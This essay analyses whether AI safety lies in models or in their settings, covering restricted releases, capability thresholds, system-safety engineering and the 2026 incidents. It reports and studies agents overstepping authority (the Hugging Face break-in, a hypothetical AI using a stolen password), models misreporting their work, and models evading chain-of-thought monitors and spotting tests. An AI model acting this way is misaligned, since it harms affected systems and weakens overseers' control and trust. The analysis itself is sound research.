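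Rivals also reproduce each other's results, usually within one to two years according to Anderljung and colleagues. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the delay at months and took this as proof that restrictions won't last. If they are right, holding a model back only delays others from matching it. But a developer that wrongly holds a model back can still release it later, whereas publishing it is irreversible. This favours caution unless the delay does too much harm, which it sometimes does, because it also holds up people who would use the model to repair hospital software. The argument therefore supports some precautions without settling how many. Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring licences could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would be justified only for the most dangerous AI work.

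### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it decided not to offer its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

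Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, which fits the claim that general skill brings dangerous skills with it.

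The maintainers of the affected software have patched these two flaws. That is better evidence than the developer's own account, which deserves some caution because a developer gains from having people think its model is powerful. Shares in several security companies had fallen by 5% to 11% after Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic made public by accident, warning that such models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Investors apparently feared that AI would reduce demand for the security companies' products.

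Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to repair as much as possible first. Kapoor and Narayanan would recognise this as building resilience, since the restriction is useful mainly because of the repairs people make while it lasts. The restriction is also easier to enforce than Meta's was. Meta handed over the weights, whereas Anthropic's partners send requests to a model hosted by Anthropic or a few cloud companies, so a partner that misbehaves can lose its access.

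OpenAI's policy sets out in advance which capabilities call for which precautions. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of the most worrying capabilities.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | When safeguards must be in place |
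|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks | Before release, with security controls during development |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological one without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | During development, whatever the plans for release |

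Anthropic makes a similar division for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse still depend mostly on release at the High level, but at the Critical level OpenAI treats a model as a hazard even if it never intends to sell it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cyberattacks. Although it had not established that Astra was over the threshold, OpenAI increased the protection of the model's weights, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

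Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that the risks of developing and testing a model inside the company grow with the model's capabilities. By then, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It estimated that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra's capabilities were only part of the reason for these measures. The company was also responding to an attack that its own agents had carried out on another company during a test in July.

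On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, but said only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first. It warned other customers that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks not obviously related to security.

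Delays and lost computing power are expensive, so they are better evidence of what a company believes than a statement of principle. They also show that a developer can identify a dangerous capability and act on it before release. But these commitments are voluntary, and OpenAI both writes the rules and decides whether it has met them. An internal committee recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The 2025 version of the policy called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. That may have satisfied the policy, if the new controls were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the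 policy's attention to risks inside the company, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally didn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system, and that OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt the limits because pausing alone put it at a competitive disadvantage. Under such a rule, a capability would count as a hazard before any model had it.

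### Germs, explosives, uranium and chemical plants

Governments already regulate some dangerous materials before anyone misuses them. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, follow rules on handling, assess the risk of theft, and submit to inspections. Similarly, a quarry usually needs a licence to store explosives, and a plant that makes nuclear fuel has to account to inspectors for its enriched uranium. In the European Union, a chemical plant must follow rules on major accidents once it holds more than a set amount of a listed substance.

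One reason for such rules is that these materials can do harm by themselves. A virus can escape through a torn glove and infect a technician, who infects others. In 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that had been stored for years in a warehouse in the port of Beirut exploded and killed more than 200 people. Too much enriched uranium in one tank can start a chain reaction by accident. Stored model weights can't cause accidents like these, so the comparison with AI would fail if such accidents were the only reason for laws on possession.

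But governments also guard dangerous materials against theft, and this comparison is much better. A sealed container of enriched uranium is mostly harmless where it is. Inspectors count it because a thief could sell it to someone who wants a bomb, and it may be impossible to recover. The same is true of the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. Weights are harder to guard than uranium in one respect, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so checking the stock wouldn't reveal the theft. But anyone who steals a frontier model also needs advanced computing hardware to run it, and that hardware is harder to hide than a disk.

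A stolen model still has to run before it does harm, and in the usual scenario the thief runs it for his own ends. So the comparison doesn't refute the causal claim that no harm happens until somebody uses the model. A law on possession is compatible with that claim, because such a law is justified if it's easier to stop a thief at the laboratory than to find him afterwards.

Another of Anderljung and colleagues' examples, the experimental aircraft, is a better comparison for training and testing. An aircraft in a hangar is as harmless as a stored model, but in the United States it needs a special certificate before anyone tests it in the air, and it has to fly under special restrictions. A test flight carries no passengers and earns no money, but it could still crash into someone's house. A model in training or testing is also running, often with working tools, so the most relevant precautions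 are those that contain what it does. A model in storage mainly needs protection from theft. OpenAI's measures in August included both kinds of precaution.

Research can also create the hazard it is meant to study. Shevlane and colleagues compare some work on dangerous models to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to learn about it. A team that trains a highly capable model to be dangerous, even just to study it, may therefore need very high security. Publishing results carries a risk too. They cite the view that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could work. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had found without telling attackers where to look.

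The comparison with anthrax is weakest on the burden the rules would impose. Very few people need anthrax, so a strict law on possessing it inconveniences hardly anyone. Millions of people have harmless uses for a general-purpose model, and most of them would be worse off if they had to register first. Officials can also list pathogens, whereas a developer may not know what its model can do until after training. These differences are strong arguments against treating every user of a capable model like a laboratory that works with anthrax. They are much weaker arguments against requiring the model's developer to guard the weights and contain its tests, because only a few companies make frontier models.

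### Dangerous compared with what?

Anderljung and colleagues qualify their argument in a way that brings it closer to the context view. They write that a model's capabilities should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They also write that a model may become less risky as society's defences improve. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends on the state of the world, and the same model could be dangerous in 2026 and fairly harmless ten years later.

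OpenAI's thresholds also work this way. The company sets thresholds for an ability only if it could lead to something that people can't already do with existing tools, and it suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Whether a model meets the High threshold for biology depends on what a novice could do without it, and whether it meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends on how well defended the world's important computer systems are. If Anthropic's partners repair enough of those systems, the next model will have to be more skilled than Astra to meet the Critical threshold.

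How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack shutting down a country's power grid is 1% a year in a world without frontier AI, and that one company releases a model without safeguards that raises it to 3%. A rival then releases an equally capable model. The rival's model adds almost nothing to the current risk, but either model alone would triple the risk in a world that had neither. If each company treats the other's model as part of the baseline, both can call their own harmless while the risk stays at 3%.

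A fixed starting point such as 2021 avoids this problem, but OpenAI's policy partly brings it back by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The clause has some logic, since restricting a capability does little good if people can get it elsewhere. But it also means that the least careful developer can lead others to weaken their precautions.

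With this qualification, Anderljung and colleagues concede much of the epistemic claim that nobody can judge how dangerous a model is without naming a context. An assessor can't judge the danger from the weights alone, and also needs to know what tools attackers already have and how good the defences are. But a developer can learn much of this while the model is still in training, without knowing whether the next customer is a hospital or a clothes shop. Danger does depend on context in this broad sense, but people who defend use-based regulation usually mean the customer, the product and the purpose, and Anderljung and colleagues concede much less about those.

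A user's identity and occupation do matter for deciding who should have access. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, who can apply for the one that best suits their work. Every tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block requests about hacking. Anthropic now relies on the kind of information about users that supporters of the context view consider essential. But it asks for this information before granting access, and does so because of what the models can do.

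## The view that a system can cause harm nobody intended

A system can do damage while carrying out an ordinary request from an honest customer. Developers can check who their customers are to help keep a capable model away from criminals, but those checks don't prevent this kind of harm.

Suppose a company lets an AI system run its network and asks it to finish the nightly backup before the staff arrive. The backup is running late because the billing service is using the same disks. The system has no permission to touch billing, but it finds another team's password in a shared file, logs in and shuts the service down. The backup finishes on time, but nobody can pay a bill for several hours. The company's purpose was harmless and no regulator would list backups as a high-risk use, so neither explains the damage. An investigator would want to know why the system used a password it had not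 been given when it could have reported that the backup would be late.

This is misalignment, since the company did not want its backup finished by those means. The causal claim is still literally true, because the harm came after somebody had put the model to use. But the claim is persuasive because it suggests that harm depends on what people use a capability for, and this company used the system for a harmless purpose, backups. The same harm could happen without a customer if a developer tested the system on the same task, using machines connected to real ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models acted against real systems, and stresses that no one had specifically authorised what they did.

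### Good scores by bad means

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that earns high scores more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a system can score well by means the developer did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

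Narayanan and Kapoor give a well-known example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agent learning to play a boat-racing game found that it could keep scoring points by circling one area and hitting the same targets, so it never finished the race. No player had a bad purpose, and the game was harmless. The problem arose because the agent could score points without finishing the race, a flaw its developers had left in place before anyone used it.

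Agents that do office work or write software learn from scores too. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu says he thinks training models relentlessly for user approval, engagement, task completion and test results teaches them to cheat, hide what they have done, flatter users and give wrong answers with too much confidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the tasks OpenAI had set them were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the agents began looking for other ways to satisfy the evaluation.

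Harm can also come from instrumental goals, which are things such as money, passwords and computing power that a system might seek because they help with almost any task. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody gave it a desire for power, but it acquires power because that helps it make paperclips, and it eventually takes the resources that people need to survive. Reward hacking depends on a flawed score, but an instrumental goal can cause trouble even when the score is right, as when the system stole a password to help finish a backup that the company did want.

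Training could produce both problems together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training agents for task success gives them goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, doing the sorts of things that worked before, and gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside a model, and simpler explanations also fit the behaviour. An agent that picks up a stray password may only have a habit from practice tasks in which stray passwords were useful. Under either explanation, the habit or goal comes from training, not from the customer who later gives the agent a job.

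### Why the premise suits misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that safety is not a model property. They wrote that their essay was "primarily about misuse", in which they included students cheating on homework as well as the acts of criminals. They thought the argument also applied to many accidents and to reward hacking, "though less strongly", but did not analyse those cases in full.

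The argument is weaker in the backup example because it depends on information a model doesn't have, such as the malicious web page behind the link in a phishing email it writes. In the backup example, the harmful step is the system's own login, and both the system and any program that monitors it have a record of that step. A developer can train a model not to use passwords it wasn't given without making it refuse to write emails or run backups. It may still be unclear whether the person who left a password in a shared file meant others to use it. But the system can check with the customer, and an honest customer, unlike a fraudster, has no reason to lie.

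Misalignment also weakens arguments that depend on the user being guilty. The company that asked for a backup committed no crime, and the threat of prison would not have changed its request. Misalignment has little effect on the case for resilience.

### Who fears what, and where they would act

Fear of misuse does not lead directly to use-based regulation, since many people who worry mainly about criminals do not oppose rules on models. Thompson (2026), for example, worries about cyberattacks and biological risks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and supports limits on releases, a position the Knight Institute essay disputed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls for software flaws to be patched before hackers can get systems that find them. It recommends regulating development, deployment and use together, as aviation authorities do when they approve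 a new aeroplane and also make rules for pilots, maintenance and landing.

People who worry mainly about misalignment usually prefer action on the model or its development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to advance more slowly and focus more on monitoring and safeguards. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposed rules "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI".

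But some people respond to misalignment by changing where and how a system runs. Narayanan and Kapoor do this in their 2025 essay and again in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026). Acemoglu recommends narrow applications, each with its own carefully calibrated measures of success, instead of a race towards general intelligence. His proposal fits the table below imperfectly, because calibrating those measures also means changing how developers train the model.

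| Main worry | Would act mainly on use and setting | Would also restrict the model or its development |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Narayanan and Kapoor in AI Snake Oil (2024) and for the Knight Institute (2026); a16z | Thompson; Lawfare |
| Misalignment | Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology (2026); Acemoglu in The Korea Times | Amodei; Korzekwa |

In the table, the claim that harm comes from use appears most convincing to someone picturing a criminal with a tool. But that person could still want to control the tool, because a government may find it easier to supervise a few developers than to catch every hacker.

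Narayanan and Kapoor appear in both rows because their essays address different harms. They still worry more about misuse and ordinary social harms than about catastrophic misalignment. Many others, including Shevlane and colleagues, worry about both misuse and misalignment. Negligence doesn't fit either row. A developer that tests a model skilled at hacking behind a weak barrier does not intend any harm, but as a commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* points out, the word "accident" sounds too innocent.

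*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. People can reach the same policy from opposite premises. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is a mere tool which people can control without technical breakthroughs, but it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, because slowing down could weaken the West's defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

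### Limiting power instead of capability

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the main defence against misalignment, like the main defence against misuse, should lie outside the model. They describe a worry that more capable AI systems may first gain more power, and that this power may then lead to a loss of human control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so these people try to ensure that a powerful system won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, but they would concentrate on limiting the power that AI systems gain.

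They borrow most of their methods from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, and designers can also make the system's actions reversible. In the backup example, giving each team separate credentials and keeping them out of shared files might have been enough. Designers can use these safeguards without knowing why the model would take a password it found.

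In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that everyday misalignment exists, such as a chatbot producing toxic text. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones resolved the question. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can settle what governments will do in ten years.

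Narayanan and Kapoor doubted the catastrophe mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that agents trained like the boat racer, to maximise a single score over a long period, would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. They regarded deception, in which a system behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

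That reasoning works for a cautious customer who gives a system more responsibility as it proves reliable. It works less well for a developer's own tests, where a system can gain access through a flaw without anyone deciding to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen this happen by September 2026. They acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology that they had given too little attention in their earlier essay to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

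They still put control before alignment, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But they don't consider control solved, and they think it will fall behind unless companies invest in it as agents improve. They are also somewhat reassured that the agents failed in public and while still bad at hiding their traces. This is less reassuring about later agents that hide their traces better than those of 2026.

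Their revised position is closer to model-level regulation than its place in the table suggests. They want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, so that companies adopt the controls. These standards would apply while a developer trains and tests a model, even with no customer involved. The standards would limit how the developer runs the model, but not how capable it can be.

### Before release and after it

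Testing a model just before release makes sense if the danger is misuse, because release suddenly lets many more people use it. Until then, only employees and invited testers can run the model, so a criminal would have to steal it or get a job at the company. A test can show what a malicious customer could do, and the developer can then add safeguards or decide not to release the model.

Release matters less if the danger is misalignment. A model runs with tools many times during training, often before it has all its safeguards. Employees may then give it access to the company's code and machines, which few customers would do with theirs. A test before release comes after all of this, so if misalignment is the danger, somebody has to supervise training and internal deployment as well. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI now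 monitors its agents with software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

Release still affects the risk from misalignment because it multiplies the number of times a model runs. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. If its developer ran 10,000 tasks a day, this would happen about once every 100 days. If customers ran 50 million tasks a day, it would happen about 50 times a day. Internal runs are fewer, but each may have more access, so misalignment needs attention both before and after release.

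Propensities are also harder to test than abilities. A model that succeeds at a hacking test has shown that it can do at least that much, but a model that behaves honestly in a situation testers invented may behave differently elsewhere if it can tell that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026. The report found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Zvi thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring the reasoning to become much less useful.

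OpenAI's report lists "malicious misuse by human actors" and "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior" as separate risks to the company's internal security. Some laws do not yet fully cover the second risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless European regulators interpret the Act's reporting duty in light of its purpose.

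### A model held back for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex work with less human help, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

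Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it could continue without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it work through obstacles. The backup example illustrates this difficulty, because a system more prone to stopping early would have left the billing service alone.

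Alignment doesn't necessarily improve from one version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its propensities, not because its capabilities were too dangerous. The company had already released GPT-6 Astra, which met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the same threshold. It called GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model its most capable releases so far for cybersecurity work. The decision also didn't depend on a dangerous customer or application, since a false account of completed work can mislead an accountant as easily as a programmer. A rule triggered only by high-risk uses or only by capability could have missed the problem.

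There is little public evidence. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. The newspaper also calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Safety may not have been the only motive, because an assistant that misreports its work is also a poor product. OpenAI was under political pressure too. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The case still shows that a developer can detect an unwanted propensity and delay a release at least partly because of it.

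It is less clear how bad a propensity has to be. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently thought the remaining fault was acceptable, but outsiders don't know what threshold it uses.

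Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. Shelving a model protects those users, but it doesn't protect people the model could reach during training or internal use. Protecting them required other measures, and OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it cut off the systems' internet access.

### Prompts, incentives and permissions

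Sceptics object to how incidents like these are described. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent that attacked Hugging Face had not run amok. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition, and argues that the danger comes from powerful tools that governments and criminals can use.

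The sceptics' stronger argument is that misalignment, like other harms, comes from context. Misaligned behaviour appears when somebody writes a particular prompt, sets a goal that may be impossible, rewards success however the system achieves it, and leaves a gap in the network. With a different prompt or no network connection, the same model might do nothing wrong. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. Many security practitioners blame the incidents of 2026 mainly on companies neglecting basic precautions.

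Much of this is compatible with misalignment. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026), by a security analyst, describes an AI that went out of bounds to achieve its defined objective. Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment in nearly the same way, as a system working as designed or commanded when the design or command did not match what people intended. This does not require volition, as with the boat racer, which never finished the race even though it had no wish to rebel.

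The incentives are also an awkward example of context. A customer who rents a model did not choose what its developer rewarded during training and usually can't find out. Those rewards shaped the model before the customer wrote a prompt. Counting training as context has the same drawback as counting it as use, because rules on training would then count as rules on context.

Comparisons between models also count against the view that context explains everything. If testers give two models the same tasks and permissions, and one exceeds its authority more often than the other by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the models. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor is evidence of this kind if the company tested both under the same conditions.

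The sceptics have a stronger case about permissions. A model without internet access can't attack a stranger's server over the internet, whatever it is inclined to do, and removing that access may be much faster than retraining the model. But companies buy agents to work without supervision, and an agent that has to ask before every step isn't much use. Permissions also help determine what counts as misbehaviour. If the company had let its teams share passwords and shut down each other's services, the same login would have been part of the job.

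## The view that harm comes from model and setting together

Some researchers think it makes little sense to ask whether AI harm comes from the model or from its setting, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a rectangle's area comes more from its length or its width. For example, a model's tendency to exceed its authority does damage only if the system's permissions allow it, and the same permissions may be harmless with a different model.

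This idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around complex machines such as aircraft and chemical plants. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and not to its parts alone. In one of her examples, an engineer can test a valve by itself and measure its reliability, which is the probability that it will do what its specification requires under given conditions. But the engineer can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. Similarly, a gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable.

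In system safety, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a child playing near a ledge, where the hazard is standing too close to the edge, whether or not he falls. The child can't honestly promise not to have an accident, because he doesn't control everything around him, but he can promise to stay at least his own height from the edge unless someone below is ready to catch him.

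This definition is narrower than "something that could cause harm". If a company lets a model run its network, the hazard in this sense is a state in which a mistaken wipe command can reach live machines that have no working backup, rather than the model's ability to wipe servers in itself. The company could avoid that state by choosing a model that doesn't make the mistake, restricting the model's permissions, or testing the backups.

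### The loss of Challenger

Leveson applies this way of thinking to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. When the shuttle's booster rockets ignited, the pressure opened tiny gaps in the joints between their sections. Rubber O-rings had to seal these gaps, but in one joint they failed, and hot gas escaped.

Leveson treats the escaping gas in the Challenger accident as the hazard and asks why the system as a whole didn't prevent it, rather than settling for the simplest explanation, that a part failed. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings and eroded them on earlier flights, and engineers had worried about how the rings would behave in the cold. Each joint had a second ring, but some people at NASA had long known that it was not a dependable backup. That information never entered the database at the Marshall Space Flight Center, and the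 people who decided to launch didn't know it. They went ahead on a cold morning despite warnings that it might not be safe.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before without this kind of disaster, so the design alone doesn't explain the accident. But testing a part by itself can still reveal a lot if the tester knows roughly what conditions the part will face. During the inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman, who knew roughly how cold a launch might be, put a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back.

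An accident can also happen when no part breaks. The software on the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, probably mistook sensor noise for a sign that the craft had landed, and shut down the engines while it was still descending. The same command would have been correct on the ground. Similarly, when an AI system uses another team's password to finish a backup, the model, the login page and the billing service may all be working as designed.

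### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues try to connect traditional safety engineering with the work of AI developers. They call the engineers' work "downstream" safety because it concerns a product in its final setting, and the developers' work "upstream" safety because it concerns a general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a particular job.

Downstream engineers study how faults lead to harm. They start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. They also work forwards from each known fault to its effects. They then try to design the system so that no single fault can create the hazard. In many industries they must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

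Upstream researchers mainly measure what a model can do. They give it standard tests, ask experts to attack it, and compare the results with thresholds for dangerous abilities. If they find a problem, they adjust the model or add safeguards, then test again.

The results of upstream tests don't fit easily into downstream analysis. If a shipping company uses a model to plan voyages, for example, its engineers can't use a finding that the model can automate cyberattacks to estimate how often it will choose a dangerous route. McDermid and colleagues say that such an ability is neither a hazard nor a type of failure in the engineers' sense. They compare it to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, which engineers call a "particular risk" because one event can have effects throughout the aircraft.

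Engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to get around AI models' rules still succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests when McDermid and colleagues wrote in January 2025. They point out that the importance of these failures depends on the context, which upstream tests largely leave out. A jailbroken chatbot that can only discuss clothes is less worrying than one that can change a patient's prescription.

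McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the fields by adapting a method in which engineers examine a design by asking what would happen if, for example, a flow were missing, too strong or of the wrong substance. For AI, the questions would come from known weaknesses of general-purpose models, such as reward hacking or poor performance in conditions unlike those in training. If a self-driving car learned on French roads, its makers could ask whether German road signs differ in ways that would make it steer dangerously. The model's developer would describe the general weakness, and the car maker would work out its consequences on the road. They call this idea speculative. It also suits accidents better than crime, and they treat the theft of a model's weights as another particular risk that needs its own methods.

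Their warning about shared faults is easier to apply now. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 100 (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But if both filters use the same underlying model, they may miss the same requests, and the figure could be close to one in 100. McDermid and colleagues have the same concern about using one AI system to check another. A hospital that buys two safeguards therefore needs to know how their developers trained them, which it can't learn by observing its own wards.

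They would divide oversight in a similar way. A shipping authority would assess AI that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator would look for dangers that cross industries, such as booking systems failing at once across every form of transport.

### Choosing between safeguards

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to AI Snake Oil in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its setting, and that finding the best place for each takes skill and careful consideration.

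O'Keefe's argument is compatible with Leveson's. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, while O'Keefe discusses where people can intervene to improve it. Better rubber in an O-ring, for example, could make a shuttle safer even though nobody can call the ring safe by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so much of the practical disagreement is about how often the model is the right thing to change.

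*Position* (2026), a paper on placing hard limits on what models can do, distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. Developers can control what a model learns from, change its weights or internal workings after training, or filter its inputs, outputs and actions once it is deployed. The paper argues for combining these safeguards because each fails in a different way when used alone.

For example, a developer could leave detailed papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data. The model might then be less useful to people who design vaccines, because they need the same knowledge. It might also work out some of the missing information by combining harmless facts. A filter would be more precise, because it could block a dangerous request while still letting approved scientists ask it. But a criminal with his own copy of the model could run it without the filter more easily than he could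 restore the missing knowledge.

### Starting from the harm

A Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes harms, which it defines as negative impacts that have already occurred, from hazards, which make future harm possible. It criticises AI developers for often starting with a worrying ability, imagining how it could hurt people, and then concentrating on safeguards for the model. It recommends starting instead with a harm that people have suffered or expect, mapping the technology and organisations that contribute to it, and then choosing where to intervene.

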